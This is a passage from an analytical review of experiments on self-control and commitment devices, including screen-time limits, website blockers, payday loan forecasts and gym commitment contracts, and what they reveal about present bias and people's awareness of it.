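The model also implies a dollar loss from overuse. People value their last minutes on an app least, so the average loss per excess hour is half of $1.09. For 24.3 excess minutes a day, this comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. The authors note that this is close to the $4.20 people would give up for the limits. But forecasts in the same study suggest that people underestimate their temptation by about a quarter. In the model, such people should value a perfect limit at only about $2.60, because the loss they expect depends on the square of the temptation they foresee. The closeness of $4.62 and $4.20 therefore supports the model less than it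 first appears to.

### What the estimate assumes

The adjustment for habit is the most doubtful step, because the experiment contradicts one of its predictions. If less use weakens the habit, the effect of the limits should grow over time. With the published parameters, it should have risen from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 41 minutes in the last three, but it shrank. Allcott and colleagues suggest two explanations for the conflict. Habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, in which case the adjustment may not apply to limits. Or people may have become less motivated to use the limits, which would have hidden the weakening of the habit. In that case, the 31 percent could still be right as an estimate of what would happen if temptation disappeared, but a limit tool would not achieve it.

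The authors call it conservative to assume that limits remove all temptation. If limits remove only part of it, as the snoozing suggests, then temptation is stronger than $1.09 an hour. However, the calculation also attributes the whole reduction in use to temptation, which would make the estimate too high if some people set limits because they lose track of time or because a survey suggested it.

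The simplest version of the model also assumes that people ignore how today's use affects tomorrow's habits when they decide how long to stay on an app. Some evidence supports this assumption. The researchers told people about the $2.50 payments three weeks in advance, and anyone who took habits fully into account would have started cutting back early to make the later reduction easier. Participants cut back early by only about 12 percent as much as the model predicts for such a person.

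The model also makes assumptions that are harder to check, including that habits fade at a constant rate, that each person's use had settled at a steady level before the experiment, and that nobody's use affects anyone else's. The last is unlikely for social media, since people use it partly because their friends do. If one person's overuse increases use by others, self-control problems would account for more of total use than the model's estimate.

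The paper also reports 19 alternative estimates, including some that allow temptation to differ between people and some based on what participants would pay. Most show a larger effect than 48 minutes. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one equation, but they all use the same volunteers.

### Who the participants were and how they set their limits

Allcott and colleagues used a survey to ask participants what limit they would like for each of the six apps, and then to encourage them to enter those limits in Phone Dashboard. They repeated this in the next survey. They expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

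The baseline answers suggest how much the guidance may have mattered. In the first survey, 34 percent of participants were "not at all" interested in limiting their apps, and 42 percent thought they used their phone the right amount. Since 89 percent of the limit group later set a binding limit, about three in ten people must have set one after saying their use was about right. Some of them may have been content with their phone use overall but unhappy about one app. A limit also counts as binding even if it would have cut off only one minute on one day. Even so, these answers make it hard to read the 89 percent as the share of people who would have sought out a limit on their own.

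Excluding people who already had a limiting app probably made little difference, because they were only about 5 percent of the sample. That low share is puzzling, given how many people used the tool once the researchers offered it. According to the 2026 brief, people rarely use the limits built into their phones, partly because they are deep in the settings menus.

The participants were also unusually cooperative. Of the 18,589 people who met the entry conditions, fewer than half agreed to take part, and only 5,320 installed Phone Dashboard and finished the first questionnaire. Just before the treatments began, the researchers warned participants that leaving later could "really damage the entire study" and offered them a last chance to withdraw. This kept later dropout low, which makes the comparison between the groups more reliable. But people who stay after such a warning may be more willing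 than most to follow a survey's suggestions, although the researchers argue that a wish to please them would not keep people using limits for 12 weeks.

The sample was younger, more educated and more female than the adult population. Reweighting it to match the population more closely increased the estimated effect of self-control problems, but could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as an interest in self-improvement. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 percent of participants said they were using their phones more than before. These limitations do not undermine the finding that access to limits caused the reduction among these participants, but they make the size of the reduction, and especially the take-up, a poor guide to what would happen if a phone maker added the same feature without drawing attention to it.

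### Trials with games, website blockers and students

Allcott and colleagues drew on a smaller experiment by Hoong (2021), which encouraged people to adopt soft limits. Hoong's participants used social media more than they had predicted and more than they considered ideal, and the limits reduced their phone use. This suggests that a limit can help even if users can override it. But because Hoong encouraged people to adopt the limits, their take-up does not show how many would have done so unprompted.

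Acland and Chow (2018), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered players of an online game optional limits on their own play. About 25 percent used them, and the median user had them on about 60 percent of the time. The users had previously played longer and more often than the non-users, which is consistent with trying to prevent overuse. Across all players offered the limits, sessions became 2.8 percent shorter and 6.1 percent less frequent on average. These averages are small partly because most players did not use the limits. If the non-users did not change their behaviour, the users must have played about a quarter fewer sessions.

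The offer also increased the number of weeks that people kept playing by 5.5 percent. Multiplying the three averages suggests that play fell by about 9 percent in a given week but by only about 4 percent over a player's whole time with the game. Acland and Chow think that the limits made the game more rewarding. If so, companies might lose little by offering them. However, Acland and Chow note in an earlier report, *Demand for Commitment in Online Gaming*, that they could measure only what happened in the game. They could not see whether players spent the time they saved on something better.

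Unlike these trials, *Online Distractions, Website Blockers, and Economic Productivity* (Marotta and Acquisti, 2017) compared limits that people chose with limits that the researchers imposed. The researchers gave 455 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, prepaid accounts with the website blocker Freedom. After two weeks without blocking, they divided the workers into three groups for another two weeks. Freedom blocked nothing for the first group, and blocked Facebook and YouTube for six hours every weekday for the second. People in the third group could block whatever they liked, for as long as they liked.

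In the first week of blocking, the imposed limits raised hourly earnings by about 24 percent compared with the group that had no blocks. Workers with imposed limits also made fewer mistakes in a later proofreading task. The workers who could choose showed no significant gain. About 70 percent of them used Freedom at least once, but these users blocked sites for only about an hour and a half a day on average. Some commented that they could not decide which sites to block, or that they chose short sessions to avoid losing their favourite sites for long.

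Marotta and Acquisti conclude that people given a free choice failed to commit themselves effectively, but their estimates leave this open. In the second week of blocking, the estimated gain in hourly earnings including bonuses was about 24 percent with imposed limits and 22 percent with chosen ones. The 22 percent estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, but it gives little reason to think that the chosen limits were worse by then. The draft was also preliminary. The evidence is stronger that the imposed limits helped, though they helped less for workers who were heavily involved with technology and social media, and may have been counterproductive for some of them.

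*Less Is Not Always More*, a more recent four-week trial with 217 people in the United States, compared partial with complete blocks on social media. Partial blocking increased the time people spent working, while complete blocking reduced it. Restrictions also worked better when they were introduced gradually. Marotta and Acquisti imposed a partial block, which covered two sites and left evenings and weekends free.

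Patterson (2015), in *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, compared limits with weaker tools among 657 students in a nine-week online statistics course run by Stanford University. One group could set daily time limits on distracting websites. Another received reminders after spending time on such sites, and a third could block them for up to an hour when opening the course page. A control group had none of these tools.

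Students who could set limits spent 24 percent more time on the course than the control group, and their grades were 0.29 standard deviations higher. They were also 11 percentage points more likely to finish, an increase of 40 percent. The reminders had no measurable effect. They should have helped if the students' main problem was losing track of time, so the result fits temptation better. However, students may have learned to ignore the messages. The blocking tool had positive but smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

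Patterson's result fits the earlier work reviewed in *SwitchTube* (2026), in which tools with stricter enforcement generally reduced screen time more. But *Before You Scroll Again* reports that users often find rigid lockouts frustrating. Patterson's participants were also a selected group. Only 18 percent of students took part, and they had to complete a survey and install the software before the first assignment was due. The limits most helped students whom Patterson would have expected to do well anyway.

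The last of these trials, reported in *From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2023), used Pocket Points, an app that gives students points for keeping their phones locked in university buildings. Students can exchange the points for discounts at shops. They earn extra points if they commit to a period of at least 10 minutes and complete it, but they can unlock the phone at any time.

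The researchers recruited 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University in 2017 and asked a random half to download the app. Of the 497 students they asked, 265 (53 percent) used it at least once. Many students already knew the app, so the request raised use by only about 25 percentage points. It raised the share who used the app more than once a week by 13 points.

Students who received the request felt 0.13 standard deviations less distracted by their phones in class. Their grades rose by 0.05 to 0.07 points on a four-point scale, but this was just short of statistically significant. The gain became larger and clearer only when the researchers left out courses that students had failed or not completed. That result calls for caution, because the app itself could have affected who failed.

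Students who said that their phones distracted them were no more likely to use Pocket Points than other students, and impatient students were less likely to use it. In the online game, by contrast, the heaviest players were the ones who wanted limits. The discounts from Pocket Points may explain the difference, since they attract students who have no trouble ignoring their phones. The discounts also mean that Pocket Points is not a pure commitment device, and a later version of the paper added the word "Incentives" to its title.

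### Why take-up ranged from 25 to 89 percent

The trials that report take-up counted different things and presented their tools in different ways.

| Trial | How people received the tool | What counted as take-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Surveys guided them through setting limits | A binding limit at any time in 12 weeks | 89% |
| Allcott and colleagues | As above | A binding limit in the last three weeks | 78% |
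| Marotta and Acquisti | Free account, to use as they preferred | Blocking a site at least once in two weeks | 70% |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Request to download an app that offers discounts | Using the app at least once in a semester | 53% |
| Acland and Chow | Optional limits for players of an online game | Using the limits | 25% |

The 70 percent take-up in the Freedom trial and the 78 percent in *Digital Addiction* reflect very different behaviour. A limit in Phone Dashboard stayed in force every day until the person changed it. The nearest equivalent in Freedom was a recurring session, which only about 10 percent of users scheduled, or about 7 percent of everyone who was free to choose. By this stricter measure, the Freedom trial had the lowest take-up in the table.

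Part of the gap probably comes from differences in guidance. Allcott and colleagues asked people for their ideal limits and then helped them enter those limits, while Marotta and Acquisti left workers to decide what to block and when. Workers who did not schedule sessions in advance had to go through the effort of deciding each time.

The timing of the restriction may also have mattered. Someone who starts a Freedom session gives up Facebook for the next hour, whereas a limit set in Phone Dashboard doesn't take effect until the next day. A present-biased person should find it much easier to choose the delayed restriction, even if both are equally strict. The delay also prevents people from raising a limit when they want more time that night. They can only snooze it, if their version allows that, or opt out of limits for good.

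## Measuring awareness through forecasts and payments

Take-up depends heavily on how researchers offer a limit, so economists also measure awareness of present bias without offering one. They compare people's forecasts of their use with their actual use, or ask how much people would value being paid to use an app less.

If people use an app more than they forecast, the gap measures how much of their bias they failed to foresee. But people with no bias and people who know their bias exactly can both forecast accurately. The value they put on a payment helps distinguish them, because it depends on how much overuse they expect.

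### Comparing forecasts with use

Allcott and colleagues collected forecasts in three of the surveys for *Digital Addiction*. They first told participants how much time per day they had spent on the six apps over the previous three weeks, then asked them to forecast their use for the next three weeks and for later three-week periods. Participants could earn a reward, randomly set at $1 or $5, if a forecast came within 15 minutes of their actual daily use.

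People in the control group, who had neither limits nor payments, used the apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had forecast for the next three weeks, or about 4 percent of their use. They underestimated their future use in every survey, although their use was fairly steady and they had just seen the latest figure for it.

The 6.1-minute error is 4 percent of people's total use, but they do not regret most of that use, so the percentage overstates their awareness of temptation. If temptation adds the 24.3 minutes a day that the limits removed at first, people failed to foresee a quarter of its effect, or $0.27 of the model's $1.09 an hour.

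The estimate that people overlook a quarter of their temptation is too high if the limits removed only part of it. People with limits still said they would ideally have used their phones 9.5 percent less, compared with 15 percent for people without limits. By that measure, the limits closed about 38 percent of the gap between actual and ideal use. Allcott and colleagues calculate that temptation would then be worth $2.82 an hour, so people would overlook only about a tenth of it.

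The error may also have causes other than naivete about present bias. People may be too optimistic about how busy they will be. In May 2020 they also had to guess how long the pandemic would keep them at home. The pandemic had given 78 percent of participants more free time, so anyone who expected normal life to resume in June had good reason to forecast less screen time. Others may have forecast a typical day and forgotten that a few very long days raise the average. Misjudging habit is a less likely cause. Participants expected the payments of $2.50 an hour to cut their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and foresaw that part of the reduction would last after the payments ended.

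The method also assumes that people report what they expect, not what they hope for. Rewarding accuracy should encourage honest forecasts, but it can lead people who know they have a self-control problem to misreport. Someone who expects to borrow too much could deliberately give a low forecast so that the reward gives them a reason to borrow less. If they then borrow too much anyway, they look naive even though they understood their problem. For this reason, *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a study of payday loan borrowers, did not reward accuracy.

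The rewards in *Digital Addiction* were probably too small for this to matter much. Participants who could earn $5 made about the same forecasts on average as those who could earn $1, and used the apps about as much. But individual forecasts among those offered $1 missed by an average of 35 minutes a day, in one direction or the other. Most of these errors cancel out across the group, leaving an average error of 6.1 minutes, which doesn't show which participants are naive.

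### Putting a value on a reason to stop

Suppose a researcher offers someone $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of an app over three weeks. The person expects to cut 20 hours and earn $50. To find the behaviour-change premium, we first need to know what the offer would be worth to someone with no self-control problem.

Without the offer, a person with no self-control problem uses the app until another hour would be worth nothing to them, so they lose almost nothing by cutting the first hour. With the offer, they keep cutting until the next hour is worth as much as the $2.50 hourly payment. If demand is linear, the value of the hours they give up rises evenly from zero to $2.50 and averages $1.25. By giving up 20 hours, they earn $50 and lose $25 worth of use. They would therefore be equally happy with the offer or with $25 in cash and no conditions.

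Now suppose the person values the offer at $45. They still expect to earn $50, so in advance they must value the 20 hours they would give up at only $5. But their forecast of how they will respond to the payment implies that the same hours will seem worth $25 at the time. The difference is $20, so they value each hour $1 less in advance than they expect to when they are using the app.

The $20 is the behaviour-change premium. As a formula,

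premium = V − (E − pΔ/2)

where V is the value the person puts on the offer, E is what they expect to earn, p is the payment per hour and Δ is the number of hours they expect to cut. Dividing the premium by Δ gives the temptation they expect, in dollars per hour. A fully naive person has a premium of zero, however strong their bias.

Unlike a fixed cap, a payment lets a sophisticated person stay on longer on evenings when they are willing to forgo $2.50 an hour, so they can value the payment even if no cap would suit them.

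The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Demand is linear. If most of the 20 hours were worth only about 25 cents each, a person with no self-control problem could also value the offer at $45. But they would never value it above $50, whatever the shape of demand.
- People are risk-neutral, meaning that an uncertain payment is worth its average to them. Someone who dislikes risk will value the offer less because they can't be sure how much they will earn, so the formula understates their premium.
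- People honestly report how much they expect to cut. If the person really expects to cut only 10 hours and earn $25, a value of $45 implies a temptation of $3.25 an hour instead of $1. Exaggerated forecasts of the cut therefore make people seem to expect less temptation than they do.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the premium doesn't show why people expect to overuse the app. Someone who tends to lose track of time might value the payment because it would make them watch the clock.

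### How much the payments were worth to participants

In *Digital Addiction*, the offer of $2.50 an hour was a payment of $50 for every hour by which a participant's average daily use over 20 days fell below a benchmark, up to $150. The benchmark was the participant's earlier average rounded up to a whole hour, so many people could earn something without changing their behaviour. Before revealing who would receive the offer, the researchers asked participants to choose between it and various sums of money.

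On average, participants valued the offer at $64, or $3.20 a day. They expected to use the apps for about 2.5 hours a day without it and 1.6 hours with it. From these forecasts, Allcott and colleagues calculate that the offer would have been worth $1.94 a day to people with no self-control problem. The premium is therefore $1.26 a day, or about $25 over the 20 days, which implies that people expected a temptation of $1.34 an hour. A table in the same appendix lists the expected cut in use as 45 minutes a day, which would raise the temptation to about $1.68 an hour.

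Participants forecast that they would earn about $60 from the offer but valued it at $64. A person with no self-control problem should not value the offer above what they expect to earn from it, so the linear-demand assumption cannot explain the higher valuation.

Confusion about the task might have inflated the values participants reported. They went down a list of choices between the offer and a sum of money that fell from $150 to zero, and the point where they switched from the money to the offer was taken as their value for it. The researchers acknowledge that such lists are hard to answer. Someone who didn't understand the task and switched near the middle would appear to value the offer at about $75, well above the $39 calculated for people with no self-control problem. Averaging many answers corrects for errors only if people err equally in both directions.

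There is also direct evidence that some participants wanted the offer as a reason to cut down. After participants made their choices, the researchers asked which of several statements best described their thinking. About 24 percent chose the one about wanting an incentive to use their phone less, even if it might mean a smaller payment. Their average premium was substantially higher than other participants', as expected if the premium measures a wish to change. However, the researchers had suggested this motive earlier in the survey, along with the opposite motive of avoiding pressure.

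If these people were the only ones with a premium, theirs would have to average about $105 for the overall average to be $25. Either many others also valued the extra push but did not give it as their main reason, or errors account for part of the premium.

People with a larger premium tended to set limits that would have removed more of their earlier use (correlation 0.47). However, heavy users may score higher on both measures because they have more hours to cut. The premium had almost no correlation (0.03) with the interest in limits that people reported in the first survey.

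The experiment provides two other estimates of the temptation people expect. Subtracting the $0.27 an hour they overlook from the total of $1.09 leaves $0.82. The $4.20 they would give up to keep the limit tool implies $1.13 an hour, if they expect the tool to remove temptation completely. With the $1.34 from the payments, these estimates suggest that participants expected a temptation of roughly $1 an hour. The $0.82 and $1.13 estimates are not fully independent, since both use the effect of the limits.

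### Borrowers who know they will be back

Payday loans are small loans that are usually due on the borrower's next payday and typically cost $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks. In early 2019, Allcott, Kim and colleagues asked 1,205 borrowers at shops in Indiana how likely they were to take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks. The average answer was 70 percent, and 74 percent of the control group took out another loan in that time.

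Experts had expected the borrowers to be less accurate. The researchers told 103 people with expertise in payday lending or behavioural economics that about 70 percent of the borrowers would borrow again, and asked them to guess what the borrowers would forecast. The average guess was that borrowers would put their chance of borrowing again at only 40 percent.

The researchers also offered $100 to borrowers who avoided payday loans for eight weeks. Borrowers expected this to lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent, which gave them a 50 percent chance of earning the money and expected earnings of $50. The formula subtracts half of $100 times the 20-point reduction, or $10, so the offer should be worth $40 to someone with no self-control problem. Borrowers valued it at $52, a premium of $12.

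Risk aversion probably makes the true premium larger. The same borrowers valued a coin flip for $100 at $42, which suggests that without a self-control problem they would also have valued the uncertain $100 at less than $40. Depending on the size of the risk adjustment, the researchers estimate that β̂ is 0.76 to 0.87 and that actual β is 0.74 to 0.83. Borrowers thus appear to have a substantial bias and to foresee most of it.

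The offer reduced borrowing by only about 4 percentage points, while borrowers had expected 20. This does not invalidate the premium, which depends on what people believe rather than what they do. But the estimate of β̂ depends heavily on whether borrowers reported their true expectations. If they actually expected a reduction of 10 points, β̂ would fall to 0.54. The researchers consider that figure out of line with estimates from other settings and take this as a sign that the answers were honest.

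### Why awareness differs so much between settings

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about awareness, estimating that people understood only 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of 0.83. They also predicted what they would choose when the time came, and the awareness estimate is based on these predictions.

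The share of the bias that people foresee, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β), is comparable across the studies. For apps, this share equals the ratio of expected to actual temptation, because the temptation of an hour is its delayed cost multiplied by 1 − β, and the delayed cost cancels out of the ratio. The table also includes gym visits, from *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019).

| Study | Activity | Actual bias | Bias people expect | Share they foresee |
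|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott, Kim and colleagues | Payday loans | β = 0.74 to 0.83 | β̂ = 0.76 to 0.87 | About 76 to 92% |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and Song | Six phone apps | $1.09 an hour | $0.82 an hour | 75% |
| Carrera and colleagues | Gym visits | β = 0.55 | β̂ = 0.84 | About 36% |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Transcription tasks | β = 0.83 | β̂ of about 0.97 to 0.98 | 9 to 18% |

The actual biases for payday loans and transcription are similar, so the strength of the bias doesn't explain the difference in awareness. Allcott, Kim and colleagues suggest that experience explains it. A payday borrower makes the same costly decision repeatedly and can easily see whether they have borrowed again. People in a laboratory experiment face an unfamiliar task with little at stake. Going to the gym offers plenty of chances to learn, but missing one visit has small consequences.

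Differences among the borrowers support this explanation. Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average. However, the two groups consist of different people, and some of the most biased borrowers may have stopped using payday loans because the loans kept turning out badly for them.

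Borrowers may also learn only about their usual behavior. Experienced borrowers were no better than inexperienced ones at predicting how much they would borrow with the $100 offer in place. They seem to have learned how often they normally borrow, which they could do by remembering past loans without understanding why they took them out. Such borrowers would forecast their normal borrowing accurately but might still misjudge how well a new incentive, or a limit, would work.

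The same concern applies to apps. People have years of experience with their phones, but the stakes on any one evening are low and few people keep count of the minutes. In *Digital Addiction*, the researchers told participants their past use just before asking for a forecast, so participants could be nearly right by repeating that number. Such information can make people more aware of their bias. When Carrera and colleagues told gym members how often they had gone in the past, and that members tend to overestimate their future visits, the share of the bias that they foresaw rose from 30 to 49 percent. The 75 percent figure for apps may therefore be too high for people who set a limit without first checking their screen time.

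The estimates also depend on how well each experiment measures present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to begin. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. Many experiments carry out only some of the choices people make, so they may underestimate the bias and therefore overestimate awareness. For example, someone with a β̂ of 0.97 foresees about 18 percent of their bias if their true β is 0.83, but only 10 percent if it is 0.7.

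## Experiments on whether commitment choices track self-control problems

If people accept commitments because they foresee their own present bias, those who accept should expect a larger self-control problem than those who refuse. To test this, researchers have to measure the problem separately from the choice, in the same people. Carrera and colleagues did this for gym visits and found almost no link between the two.

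The researchers followed 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city for four weeks. Exercise takes effort now and brings health later, so present bias makes people go to the gym too rarely. In an online survey, members forecast their visits for the next four weeks, with no reward and with rewards of $1 to $12 a visit, and stated what each reward would be worth to them. The researchers used these answers to calculate a behaviour-change premium for each member. They also combined the answers with attendance records to estimate the average β of 0.55 and β̂ of 0.84.

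### Committing to more visits and to fewer

The survey then offered commitment contracts. Members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the four weeks. In the first two of the study's three rounds, they also made this choice for 8 and 16 visits. The conditional offer can never pay more than the unconditional one, so its only possible benefit to a member is pressure to go. Even so, 64 percent chose it for 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16.

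In the third round, the researchers gave a random third of members the $80 reward for 12 visits. The reward raised attendance by 3.5 visits among members who had wanted the contract, although 35 percent of them missed the target, and by 4.0 visits among members who had not wanted it. The reward therefore worked at least as well on those who had not wanted the contract, even though high take-up and a clear effect on behaviour usually count as evidence that people know their weakness and use contracts to correct it.

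The survey also offered the opposite contracts, which paid $80 only to members who stayed below 8, 12 or 16 visits.

| Threshold | Chose the contract for more visits | Chose the contract for fewer visits | Chose "fewer" among those who chose "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Carrera and colleagues found that about half of the members who committed to more gym visits also committed to fewer. Some members may have wanted to exercise less, for example because they went to the gym to avoid studying. But no self-control problem makes both contracts attractive at the same threshold. A member who expects to go too seldom should refuse to risk $80 on staying away, and the reverse holds for a member who expects to go too often.

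The overlap is also larger than chance would produce. Of the members who committed to at least 12 visits, 43 percent also chose the opposite contract, compared with 31 percent of the whole group. The two figures would be equal if the choices were unrelated, and the first should have been lower than the second if self-control problems drove the choices.

Inattention doesn't explain the result. The instructions underlined the difference between the contracts, and leaving out the few members who failed attention or comprehension checks lowered the take-up of "fewer" contracts only from 31 to 30 percent. Members who expected to make many visits thought they would probably meet the "more" target and miss the "fewer" target, even if they had chosen both contracts. People also weren't mainly choosing contracts they expected to fulfil anyway, since members whose forecasts were well above the limit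 in a "fewer" contract were nearly as likely as everyone else to choose it.

### How errors and politeness create demand

Carrera and colleagues propose two explanations, which can operate together. In their model, a member who foresees no bias takes the contract if

εV + η > 80

where V is what the conditional $80 is worth to the member, ε is an error in judging that value, and η is the appeal of saying yes. The error equals 1 on average, so members do not overvalue contracts as a group.

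If the conditional $80 is worth $70 to a member, they refuse the contract when they judge its value correctly or underestimate it by 20 percent, but accept when they overestimate it by 20 percent, at $84. Errors that cancel out on average can therefore still raise take-up. Carrera and colleagues give a simple example in which 5 percent of people want an option and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly. As a result, 14 percent choose the option, about two-thirds of them by mistake.

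The second term, η, covers people who like to accept offers, feel pressure to please the researchers, or assume that a university would only offer something worthwhile. Such people will tend to accept both contracts. People also differ in how badly they misjudge contracts, which has the same effect because those who make the largest errors are the most likely to accept either one.

The rewards provide separate evidence that some members liked incentives for their own sake. On average, members expected to earn $12.92 from a reward of $1 a visit but valued it at $18.30. Even those who thought it would not change their attendance valued it above their expected earnings, so a wish to change their behaviour cannot explain the extra value. The extra value disappeared for these members when Carrera and colleagues looked only at increases from one reward to a larger one. The researchers' preferred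 estimate of the premium, $1.78 per additional visit, therefore leaves out the first dollar. Including it would raise the estimate to $3.00.

These problems may affect much of the earlier evidence. Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies of commitment take-up, and only 17 mentioned confusion, social pressure or a similar alternative explanation. The gym members were also unusually good with numbers, so they were probably less prone to such errors than the participants in many of those studies.

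### Who took the contracts

In the gym experiment, take-up barely rose with the self-control problem that members perceived, which makes errors in some choices matter more. A member whose behaviour-change premium was one standard deviation above average was only about 2 percentage points more likely to take a contract for more visits. Members who overestimated their attendance the most, and so seemed least aware of their bias, were more likely than others to take one.

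The premium is a noisy measure for any one person, which weakens its correlation with other variables. A member's premiums for two different increases in the reward had a correlation of only 0.17. But a standard correction for this much noise would raise the 2 points only to about 3. The premium also rose clearly with the gap between a member's goal and their forecast, so it does measure something about how people see themselves.

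The contract for 16 visits may be a partial exception. The members who chose it had an estimated β of 0.47 and β̂ of 0.75, compared with 0.55 and 0.84 for all members. Carrera and colleagues consider such differences small, and the estimates are imprecise, but the differences are in the direction the theory predicts. Stricter commitments may attract people who are somewhat better suited to them.

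### Why greater awareness lowered demand

To test whether awareness causes people to want contracts, the researchers gave half of the members information before the survey. In the first round, this half saw a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks, which changed neither their forecasts nor their take-up of contracts. In the later rounds, the members given information also had to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and they read that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week.

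The fuller version made members more aware of their bias and tripled the average behaviour-change premium, from $0.66 to about $2 for each dollar of reward. Yet it reduced take-up of contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points, from 52 percent.

For example, suppose a single visit brings $6 of later health benefits and takes effort worth between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. A contract charges the member $2 for staying at home.

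A member who foresees no bias expects to go whenever the effort is below $6, or below $8 under the contract. They expect the contract to cost them 60 cents on average, with 40 cents in penalties and 20 cents from going on days when the effort exceeds the benefit. A member with a β̂ of 0.5 expects to go only when the effort is below $3, or $4 under the contract. The additional visits are worth 25 cents to them, but the expected penalty is $1.20, so they expect to lose 95 cents.

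Neither member should want the contract, but the more aware one expects to lose more from it. If people sometimes choose it by mistake, the more aware member is less likely to do so. Members may have realised that they would probably miss the target and forfeit $80, so the fall in take-up is not evidence that the information confused them.

This reversal depends on the member being able to stay at home and pay. If a contract could force the visit, it would cost the aware member 35 cents and the unaware member 80 cents, so awareness would make the contract more attractive. A hard limit that closes an app is more like a contract that forces the visit, so the gym result is a better guide to contracts with money at stake than to app blocks.

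### How people fared under the contracts

Carrera and colleagues used their estimates to calculate how the contracts affected members' welfare, judged with β set to 1. The average person who chose a contract lost an estimated $7.91 with the 8-visit contract, $18.69 with the 12-visit contract and $10.51 with the 16-visit contract.

Almost all of the loss on the 12-visit contract comes from forfeited money. In the model, about a quarter of those who choose it miss the target, which costs about $20 per person on average. The extra visits are worth only about $2.50 per person after subtracting the effort, partly because present-biased members put off going and then crowd too many visits into the final days to save their $80. The model may understate the loss, since 35 percent missed the target in the experiment.

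Someone else receives the money that members forfeit, so it is not a loss to society. On that basis, offering the contract produced a small gain of $1.21 per member. A plain subsidy of $1.90 a visit would have increased attendance by the same amount and produced a gain of $4.39, because it gives everyone the same incentive and applies from the first day. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the best subsidy is $7.54 a visit.

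The welfare result applies most directly to tools such as stickK, where users stake their own money. Savings contracts can fail in the same way. *When Commitment Fails* reports that 55 percent of clients defaulted on plans they had chosen. Someone who exceeds an ordinary screen-time limit forfeits nothing, so the largest part of the estimated loss would not arise. A limit could still do harm by stopping worthwhile use, which the gym experiment does not measure.

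### Do the same doubts apply to screen-time limits?

Participants in *Digital Addiction* may also have set limits partly by mistake or out of politeness, especially since surveys guided them through setting them. Allcott and colleagues give three reasons to think this matters less in their study.

They point out that gym members made a single choice about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. This is a good answer to the concern about errors, because someone who sets a limit by mistake finds out when the app closes and can raise or remove it from the next day. Yet 78 percent still had a binding limit in the last three weeks.

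The fact that people kept their limits is a weaker answer to the concern that they were just being polite to the researchers, because keeping a limit took no effort. But if they were just being polite, they put up with weeks of interruptions to do so. Many could also have snoozed their limits every time, yet average use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the last week.

Allcott and colleagues' next reason is that participants put a higher value on payments for reducing their phone use than people without a self-control problem would have. Carrera and colleagues prefer this method because random errors in valuations cancel out across a group. However, it does not remove the effect of liking incentives in general. Carrera and colleagues could do that in their gym study by comparing several rewards, but Allcott and colleagues offered only one rate of payment.

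Gym members seem to have valued receiving any incentive at all at almost $5, since their premium was about $6 for the first dollar of reward and $1.20 for each later dollar. As a rough estimate, a similar preference among the phone users would explain a fifth of their $25 premium, so their payments are still good evidence that people expected to overuse their apps. However, we can't tell from an average whether the people who set limits were the ones who expected overuse.

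In *Digital Addiction*, people with a larger behaviour-change premium set stricter limits, unlike in the gym experiment. The limits also helped people more if they had shown more interest in cutting down and more signs of addiction in the first survey. If take-up had been mostly random, neither pattern should have appeared.

But heavy use may explain part of the link between the premium and strict limits. The measures could also be correlated because some participants wanted to please the researchers, since the same person might report being addicted, praise the payments and set a strict limit. The gym researchers detected this tendency to agree by offering the opposite contract. Allcott and colleagues did not offer people a way to commit to more time on Facebook. If many of those who set limits had also accepted such an offer, the correlations would be much less convincing.

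Together, the replies make it unlikely that error explains most of the demand for limits in *Digital Addiction*. It is less clear how much the wording and timing of the surveys raised that demand.

### When commitment has a price

Charging for a commitment also tests whether people value it. The evidence from experiments on work is mixed. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked people to divide tedious tasks between dates, then offered them a way to bind themselves to their earlier plans. Those who postponed more work when it became immediate were more likely to want the binding option, as the theory predicts. According to Carrera and colleagues, 59 percent accepted it, but demand fell substantially once it had a small price.

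The fall might mean that most people, perhaps including some who expected to keep to their plans anyway, saw little benefit in committing and accepted only because it was free. Carrera and colleagues add that small errors could produce the same pattern. When a commitment is worth almost nothing to people, a slight error is enough to make them accept it for free but not to make them pay. Large errors would have kept some people buying at higher prices. A price therefore removes much of the casual demand, but the remaining buyers may include people who badly overestimate the commitment's value.

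Take-up also depends on whose money is at risk. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, on average 22 percent of people chose contracts with a penalty when they had to stake their own money, compared with 47 percent when the researchers supplied it. The studies differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to check what people stood to lose before comparing take-up rates.

By comparison, demand for the limit tool in *Digital Addiction* remained fairly strong, as 58 percent of those who had used it would give up some money to keep it. Because they already knew what the tool did, they may have been surer of its value than people offered a new contract.

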